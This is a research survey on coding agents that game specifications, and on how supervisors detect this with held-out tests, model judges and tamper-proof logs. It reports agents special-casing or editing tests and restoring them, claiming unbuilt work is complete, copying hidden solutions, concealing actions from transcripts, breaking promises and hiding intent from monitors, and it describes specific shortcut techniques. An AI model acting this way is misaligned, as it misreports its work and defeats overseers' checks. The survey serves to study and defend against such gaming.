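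The other result comes from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. Nobody had developed it against *SpecBench*'s tests, so it can't have gamed them. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, instead of reporting an error. Its developers had used a large public test suite that contained only valid programs, so this was ordinary overfitting to incomplete tests.

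A small gap isn't proof of good work either. Some attempts at the C compiler had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. A supervisor choosing between programs should therefore compare their held-out scores. The gap is better for judging how much the scores on the visible tests overstate how well a program works.

An earlier study by the same researchers, included with the *SpecBench* paper, has a similar problem with its label. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the study counted it as reward hacking when a program ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. But a real speedup can make no difference to training if the training run spends little time on that program. The rise shows that long optimization against a narrow measure brings less and less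 real benefit, whatever the agent intends.

Agents also overfit in this way when they can't see the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, the tests are normally hidden from the agent. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reran published solutions against stronger tests, and the scores of leading models fell by about 15 to 19 points. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 74.4% to 58.0% but stayed in first place. Since the agents hadn't seen the original tests, special-casing probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

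### A finished demo and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe a failure that more tests of the same kind would not have caught. The Microsoft researchers asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a table component for web pages. The original was written for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the agent had to recreate it as a library that other developers could use in applications built with another framework, Angular.

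The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. The tests needed a page to run on, so to use them an agent also had to build a small demo application. The agent could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

There were 18 runs, three for each combination of model and instructions. In some runs the agent had no access to the tests. In others it had access and a warning to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the rest it had access, no warning and somewhat looser instructions. The researchers then checked whether the demo used four parts of each library (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation).

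| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Runs with unused or missing parts | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs with unused or missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11 the demo did some of the library's work itself. In some cases the library had a component for that work, such as a sorting service, but the demo never called it, and in others the library had no such component. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and then reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing". In the remaining run, which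 scored 161, the agent built a real library. This was the only run in which the agent never ran the tests.

To confirm that a part of the library was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced the body of its function with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that feature. One GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run had both passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, the GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29, so its demo must have been using a separate copy. The Claude version failed 12 of them. The researchers disabled all 12 library parts they had classified as present but unused, and doing so never changed the test results.

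This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the right outputs. It resembles methods that test a formal specification by altering the program, but here the alteration shows whether the tests exercise the requested code at all.

Ma and colleagues deny that the agents were cheating. The agents had no flaw in the tests to exploit, because a correct library would have passed every test, the agents couldn't read the test code, and the tests didn't require incorrect behavior. The agents passed fair tests but neglected what they had been asked to deliver. The researchers call this "building to the test".

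That is a reasonable description of the tests, but it doesn't settle what the agents were doing. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", referring to the software that runs the tests, and later declared the library complete. The researchers discuss whether to blame a lack of integrity or a lack of competence, and find evidence for both. These runs count as specification gaming whatever the agent's motives, though they don't involve special-casing or tampering. The demo's sorting may work perfectly on new data, in which case held-out tests that operated the same demo would pass too. A test that imported the library into a fresh application would expose the problem.

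Comparing the conditions requires care because agents without access to the tests built no demos, so none could bypass the library. The researchers wrote a demo for each of these runs and connected it to the library themselves. Still, those libraries contained all four parts, whereas several of the later ones did not. With three runs per cell, the study shows that this failure happens but provides little evidence of how often.

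Without the tests, the agents missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviors, so the results aren't a reason to withhold tests. Claude with the warning had the best result in the study, passing everything in all three runs and using its library throughout. Even then, it skipped some work that the tests didn't cover. Claude had written its own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package when it had no access to the tests, but it did neither in its six runs with access.

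### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids confusing gaming with lack of skill by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It changes the tests of programming tasks so that they contradict the written request. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The benchmark instructs agents to put the specification before the tests, so any program that passes all the tests has taken a forbidden shortcut.

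The benchmark changes tests in two ways. A one-off change gives a single test a wrong expected value. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so that, for example, f(2) must equal both 4 and 5. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded an altered test if the original correct solution or an unchanged program could pass it.

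GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a one-off change and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a one-off change. More capable models generally had higher pass rates on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models did better than an older one, with lower pass rates.

*SpecBench* found the opposite relation between capability and what it calls reward hacking. The two results are compatible because a more capable model is better both at building working systems and at finding a way past an impossible test. Using one name for both measurements is therefore misleading.

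Zhong and colleagues sorted the shortcuts into four groups: editing the tests, special-casing the tested input, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and counting calls to a function so that its answer changes on the second call. The last method can pass even two conflicting tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

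The instructions made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 took a shortcut 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. GPT-5 and o3 still took shortcuts more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification, so the loosest version's additional order to pass all the tests doesn't fully explain the behavior. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

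Letting models submit a message asking for human intervention worked better there. GPT-5's shortcut rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other shortcuts. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful shortcuts but worsened results on ordinary tasks.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

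Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench half of the benchmark:

| Model | One test changed | Conflicting tests | All impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every shortcut was a special case in the program. The agents could edit the tests, but no passing run contained an edited test. Because one special case can't satisfy two conflicting tests, the overall percentages depend on the mix of tasks, and the first column better shows what these models do when a shortcut is easy.

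Capability doesn't explain the pattern. Sonnet's rate was far higher than the stronger model Opus's, and also higher than the weaker model Haiku's. Haiku solved 57 of 60 tasks in their original form, so it could write a program that needed only one special case.

Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average rate from 33% to 38%, which is consistent with agents taking shortcuts after repeated failure. Ghosh found little sign of this in the newer models. In 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of failed test runs in a row did not predict better than chance which agents would take a shortcut. The agents had apparently read the test file, noticed the odd value and written code to fit it.

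Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests reduced its shortcuts from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. This is encouraging, but the sentence named the exact shortcut, and a supervisor can't list every shortcut in advance.

Anthropic also runs its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's published results, Claude Mythos Preview took a shortcut on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when told not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The tasks differ from Ghosh's, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the 5.5 models are an improvement.

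### Whether reinforcement learning increases gaming

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the scoring has flaws, this could teach the model to exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for such an effect in eight settings, of which they count three as coding tasks:

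| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including an incorrect one |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file describing a task is empty |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Customer service | Sending the feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
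| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to reward |
| Multiple choice between actions | Picking a harmful action that earns a high reward |

All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These are models from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

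To study the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from it. In each pair, the model with more reinforcement learning gamed more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the other settings.

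The rise in gaming on coding tasks may partly reflect greater skill, because a model can't game a programming task with one wrong test until it has solved the rest of the problem. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems and special-cases the bad test in half of those, so it games 20% of the tasks. If training raises the share it can solve to 80% and it still special-cases the bad test half of the time, it games 40%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in the data entry task, where the earlier models often couldn't get far enough to game anything.

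The multiple-choice settings are better evidence on this point, since picking an option takes little skill, and the average rate outside coding did rise. But those figures also have a weakness. In the customer service and email settings, the score is the difference between two rates, and the researchers count negative differences as zero, so random variation can push the score above zero but not below it.

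Training within the four pairs also differed in more than one respect. The second OLMo model, for example, went through another kind of preference training as well as reinforcement learning. The results therefore support the claim that the training behind today's reasoning models tends to increase gaming, but they are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone causes the increase. They are also weaker evidence that gaming originates in reinforcement learning, because the earlier models gamed too.

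Reasoning effort had a smaller effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling the models not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate of gaming for all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction helped least on the programming problems.

### Gaming on ordinary tasks

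An agent can't succeed honestly on an impossible task, but it can on most real work, so unearned passes could be much rarer there. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for them on standard benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the rate was 27.9% for GPT-5.1 Codex (29 of 104). Newer models had far lower rates, at 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol (2 of 104), 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra (4 of 96) and zero for Claude Fable 5.1 (0 of 36). With only 36 cases, the true rate for Fable could be as high as about 10%.

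In other tests, however, the evaluation organization METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. One way of treating the cheated runs gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered neither figure reliable.

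An agent can also pass the tests by extracting a hidden solution, without overfitting, special-casing or altering a test. A similar shortcut was common in *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models must rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers gave the models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. Held-out tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied code works. Copying ruins a measurement of what the model can build, but a user who only wants a working program might not object, provided the license allows it.

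## Detecting the gap with hidden tests, judges and protected records

Supervisors have three main ways to catch a program that passes the visible tests without doing what the user asked. Held-out tests, which many papers call hidden tests, show how the program behaves on inputs the agent hasn't seen. A judge, usually another language model, reads the code and the request. A protected record, stored where the agent can't change it, shows which commands the agent ran and which files it edited. Each of them misses some failures:

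| Failure | Held-out tests | Judge | Protected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that lists the answers to the visible tests | Fail on new inputs | Sees the list | Shows the agent opening the test file, which is often legitimate |
| Features that work alone but not together | Fail if a test combines them | Can easily miss it without running the code | Shows nothing unusual |
| A demo that bypasses the requested library | Pass if they operate the demo | Sees it if it reads the whole project | Shows nothing unusual |
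| Tests edited, run and then restored | Depend on the final code | Sees nothing in the final files | Shows the edits |

### Comparing detectors on the same programs

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detectors on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers had removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

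Nine of the problems had unfair tests. In one, the task is to find any pair of numbers that meets a certain condition. For the input 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Gabor and colleagues call such problems ambiguous and report them separately. The table shows the results for the other 145.

| Outcome | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
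|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution follows some general method but doesn't solve the whole problem. In one case, Claude Code tried every arrangement for n up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, guessing that most large cases have that answer. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking.

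They then reviewed 27 suspicious submissions by hand. Fourteen submissions had passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every test.

Checking for edited test files turned up little. Gemini changed the test script in one run, but its solution was correct anyway. In five other runs, it deleted the script after passing, apparently to tidy up.

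The judges did better. GPT-5, which saw the problem and the final code, caught every reward hack by Codex and Claude Code on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on these problems. When a program passed only the visible tests and GPT-5 called it honest, the human reviewers always agreed. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests bring only a minimal improvement.

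The judges' perfect record is based on only four cases, the submissions on the unambiguous problems in which Codex and Claude Code special-cased the tests. The researchers spot-checked some of the submissions that no detector had flagged and assumed the rest were honest, so they could have missed a well-hidden shortcut.

As the judge, GPT-5 also missed two reward hacks on the nine ambiguous problems. In both, the agent had written code to match an incorrect test. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake. Showing it the tests would probably help. Short contest problems are easy to judge, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges in *ImpossibleBench* did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench ones.

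### Why held-out tests find more on SpecBench

Held-out tests added little here but revealed large gaps on *SpecBench*. One reason is that Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests, while *SpecBench*'s combine features that its visible tests exercise separately. A program that only looks up the visible answers will fail most of the randomly drawn tests, but a program that is wrong on 5% of such cases has a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95^10). *SpecBench*'s held-out tests check something the agent's own testing had left out. If its designers had instead held back a random tenth of the visible tests, most of the gaps would probably have been much smaller.

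The two benchmarks also measure different things. Gabor and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent had taken a shortcut, so an honest program that fails a held-out test is a false alarm. That failure is a correct detection in *SpecBench*, which measures whether the program works. Most of the failures its researchers inspected came from features that didn't work together. A judge looking for cheating should pass those programs, while a judge looking for bugs would have to find the problem in thousands of lines of code.

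A supervisor who wants to know whether the software works needs held-out tests that use it in new ways. More tests of the same kind as before are a poor substitute. A judge is more useful for working out why a program failed and for finding shortcuts that the tests accept.

### A record outside the agent's reach

Tests and judges usually examine the files an agent leaves behind. Truthgate, the system Ghosh used to study shortcuts on impossible tasks, also records how the agent produced them:

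1. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with no network access.
2. A program outside the container logs every tool call and signs the log cryptographically, so that anyone can detect a later change to it.
3. The operating system counts attempts to use the network.
4. When the agent finishes, the container stops. The host machine copies the files and runs both the visible tests and a hidden set on the copy.

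Ghosh compared two ways of using this record on 55 runs with shortcuts and 202 honest runs. Fixed rules, such as flagging a solution that contains values from the tests, caught 27 of the 55. The rules missed special cases that looked like ordinary code, such as a line that returns 0 when M is 0. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55. Each method also flagged five honest runs, mostly because they did something odd, such as trying to install a package over the network.

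The judge belongs to the same model family as the agents, and the agents had not tried to disguise their shortcuts. Ghosh therefore scripted 140 more shortcuts, some of which encoded the test values or replaced the test file with a link. The judge caught those too, but it was reading a record that the agent couldn't alter.

Asking the agent worked just as well. After each run, Ghosh told the model that the task was finished and asked what it had changed, why, and what the user should know. The model disclosed the special case in all 55 cases, so a judge that read only these reports caught every one. Unprompted, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. Asking takes a supervisor almost no effort, but the question's wording encourages disclosure, and an agent trained to please its reader might be less frank.

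The log was most useful for actions that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet edited the test file so that the impossible check would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original, so comparing the final test file with a saved copy would have shown no difference. In a separate pilot with 40 runs, five agents wrote a report saying that the tests passed when they had not yet run them. The tests then failed, and all five corrected their reports before finishing.

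Many systems store the agent's transcript on the machine where the agent works. Ghosh scripted an agent that read a planted password, tried to send it over the network and then deleted those steps from its transcript. A simple keyword-based judge flagged nothing in the edited transcript, but it caught the agent when it read an unsigned copy kept outside the container. Keeping the record out of the agent's reach therefore stops the agent from hiding its actions, while a signature protects against later changes by anyone else. In the pilot, Sonnet could have edited its transcript but never did in 40 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

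### Whether warnings change what agents do

Besides telling Sonnet not to special-case tests, Ghosh tried three other sentences, which warned that its work would be reviewed or recorded. Ghosh tested each sentence on the same 60 impossible tasks.

| What the added sentence said | Tasks with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
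| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks under every version, so any drop in its ability to do honest work was small at most.

The last sentence worked best even though it mentions no observer, so the warnings may have served simply as reminders of how the model was supposed to work, rather than as threats of getting caught.

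A warning could also lead a model to take shortcuts where it believes it isn't being recorded. Ghosh checked this by giving Sonnet a second command line and falsely describing it as private and unrecorded. Sonnet took shortcuts on four of 60 tasks, compared with six when it had only the notice about recording and 24 with no notice. It wrote none of the four through the "private" command line. These results cover one model and one kind of shortcut, and Ghosh cautions that the effect may not persist after further training.

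### When the held-out tests are wrong

Everything above treats a held-out test as a fair check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often that assumption can fail. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

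| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the request never mentions |
| The tests check features missing from the request | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, but the request describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and bad tests can make a problem hard. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, though some of the 362 problems outside that group may also be flawed.

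Tests can also accept bad code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers, who are the developers who decide which changes go into a project, would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

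That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Some of the rejections were only about style, which the tests were not meant to check. In others, the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review.

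After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Most of the problems again made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified inadequate tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

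The company Datacurve estimated both kinds of error for the same benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. A language model decided which solutions were correct, and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so the figures are rough. They are still useful for working out what a pass is worth:

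| Share of solutions that are correct | Share that pass | Correct among those that pass | Correct among those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 93% | 28% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% | 3% |

With a strong agent, the main problem is that held-out tests reject good work, since more than a quarter of the solutions that fail are correct. With a weak agent or a very hard task, half of the solutions that pass are wrong. A supervisor should therefore read some failing and some passing solutions before trusting a set of held-out tests.

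### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, combines tests with other checks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are short, so the agent has to infer the remaining requirements from the code and the project's guidelines, as a new contributor would.

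For each task, the maintainer lists the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, along with less important signs of quality. Ordinary tests check behavior. Other checks run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and confirm that the change doesn't touch unrelated files. A language model reviews the style and design. If correct code fails a test only because it uses a different function name, another model adapts the test.

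Task writers also test the grading itself. They try to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might, which exposes checks that are too weak. Then they try a valid solution that differs from the reference, which exposes checks that are too strict.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements than the previous version. Many of these requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if the request reports a bug and similar code elsewhere has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A visible test for the reported bug would pass even if the agent fixed only that one. The table shows the launch scores on both versions.

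| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A change scores zero if it misses any essential requirement. Otherwise, it earns points for the quality checks it passes. Because a mergeable change can score less than 100%, the share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores and probably somewhat higher.

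Software that works correctly can also get a low score. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the change failed an essential requirement because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed the function. Many maintainers would agree with that decision, but METR's 68% suggests others might not. FrontierCode measures agreement with one careful maintainer per task. That is closer than a test result to what a user wants, but it is still a specification.

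### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test is informative because nothing about it has influenced the program. That stops being true as soon as someone uses its result to decide what to try next.

The simplest case is an agent that tries again after each failure. Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing all the held-out tests by luck. If the agent can submit 20 different wrong programs and stop at the first pass, the chance that one gets through rises to 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. This can happen even if the agent learns only "pass" or "fail", as it did with the students and the language models whose code overfitted to tests they couldn't read. A more detailed message, such as "fails on an empty list", makes the tests unreliable sooner because the agent can write a special case for that input.

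Choosing among finished programs has a similar effect. If 20 programs would each pass 80% of all possible tests of some kind, their scores on 100 held-out tests will vary by chance, and the best score will typically be about 87%. A supervisor who picks that program and reports its score overstates its quality by about seven points. Picking the program with the best score is still sensible, but an unbiased estimate of its quality requires further tests that weren't used to choose it.

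Published tests can leak through training as well. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one Django problem, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this parameter in a later version. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes when prompted, so a correct answer could come partly from memory.

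Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private for this reason, but let other companies have their models evaluated. Keeping the tasks secret prevents models from memorizing the solutions, though a company that adjusts its training after every score would still, more slowly, fit its models to the benchmark.

Training a model against a judge can also make the judge less effective. Ghosh cites experiments at OpenAI in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of instances of two kinds of shortcut, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. When the researchers trained the model too hard against the monitor, it kept taking shortcuts but learned to hide its intent.

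A supervisor can slow this down by revealing only an overall result and limiting the number of submissions. Once a held-out test has guided a repair, the supervisor can add it to the visible tests, where it can still catch the old bug if it returns, and write a new held-out test. The new test should check the same requirement in a different way, since the agent's special case may still pass if only the numbers change.

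## Which techniques carry over to coding agents, premise by premise

The argument for borrowing methods from program synthesis is that they lead to fewer wrong programs when the specification is incomplete, and that coding agents also work from incomplete specifications. The same methods should therefore help people supervise these agents.

This follows only if agents resemble the older synthesizers in the respects that made the methods work. There are at least six premises:

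1. An intended program is among the candidates.
2. Nothing has shaped the generator, the system that writes the candidates, to please the check.
3. The candidates err independently of one another.
4. Someone can run the candidates and compare them on the inputs that matter.
5. Someone can recognize the right behavior.
6. The check is out of the program's reach.

### An intended program is among the candidates

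Whether a classical synthesizer's search space contained a correct program depended on the language it used. The space did contain one for most of the spreadsheet tasks Flash Fill was designed to handle. It mostly did not for GenProg, whose possible edits included few correct patches. The bounds on how many questions a synthesizer needs all assume that a correct program is in the space.

Agents write in general-purpose languages, which can express almost any program a user might want. The difficulty is making sure that a small sample of candidate programs includes a correct one. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had an early OpenAI language model translate English questions into database queries, and kept the 16 most frequent kinds of query for each question. At least one of the 16 was correct for 88% of 240 questions,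 whereas the model's most likely query was correct for 59%. On the hardest questions, the 16 included a correct query only 69% of the time.

Current models do far better on tasks of that size, but people also give agents much larger tasks. Suppose a project leaves 20 independent decisions open, and each version has a 90% chance of making each decision as the user would want. Only 12% of versions get all 20 right, so a batch of five has less than an even chance of containing a fully correct one. This is a serious problem for any method that picks one version from a list.

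The supervisor can avoid this problem by comparing the versions one decision at a time. For each decision, at least one of the five versions is almost certain to be right, so the user's answers can identify the right choices even if no version made all of them. Someone then has to build and test a program that combines those choices. The calculation also assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful.

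### Nothing has shaped the generator to please the check

An enumerating synthesizer generates programs in an order that doesn't depend on the tests, so a wrong program passes only by chance. GenProg favored edits that passed more tests, but it started afresh with each bug. The premise therefore held across tasks, though not always within a single task.

Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning on many tasks with automatic graders, so a habit that satisfies graders can carry over to new work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to show how this can happen without anyone rewarding the habit. In the model, only the quality of an action earned reward, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions spread too. A trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

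For example, suppose half of a model's attempts involve guessing what the tests will check, and that these attempts pass 80% of the time while the others pass 60%. If each round of training reproduces only the attempts that pass, the share that involve guessing rises to 57% after one round and 95% after ten.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such an effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to tell from one that aims to help the user, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.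 The measure is

gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds so that styles the model already used very often or very rarely could be compared fairly with the rest. They tested four stages of a reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

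Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The documents said the grader valued one of these and OpenAI's leadership valued the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
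|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the released model had safety training that these versions lacked. Most of the tasks were short. The increase was smaller and less consistent on the evaluation built from ordinary programming exercises, the one closest to a supervisor's situation. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken the premise.

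Training on tests mostly makes agents more useful, because passing tests usually takes good code, but it also changes how likely a passing program is to be right. Suppose 80% of an agent's programs are right and always pass. If 5% of the wrong ones also pass, a program that passes is right 99% of the time. If training raises that 5% to 50%, the figure falls to 89%. Kali's deletions showed that tests can be weak even without such training, but a trained agent is better at finding the weakness.

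A supervisor can partly compensate by using a different kind of check from the tests the agent expects, such as disabling a library function to see whether anything depends on it. Ranking is harder to fix because a language model's own preference among programs comes from the same training.

### The candidates err independently

Agreement among five versions of a program from a coding agent is good evidence that they are correct only if they wouldn't all contain the same mistake. Classical synthesizers seldom needed this premise, because many of them could search until they had ruled out every rival program. A supervisor who has only the five versions can't do that.

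Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by people fail independently. In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the majority's output counts as correct. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more.

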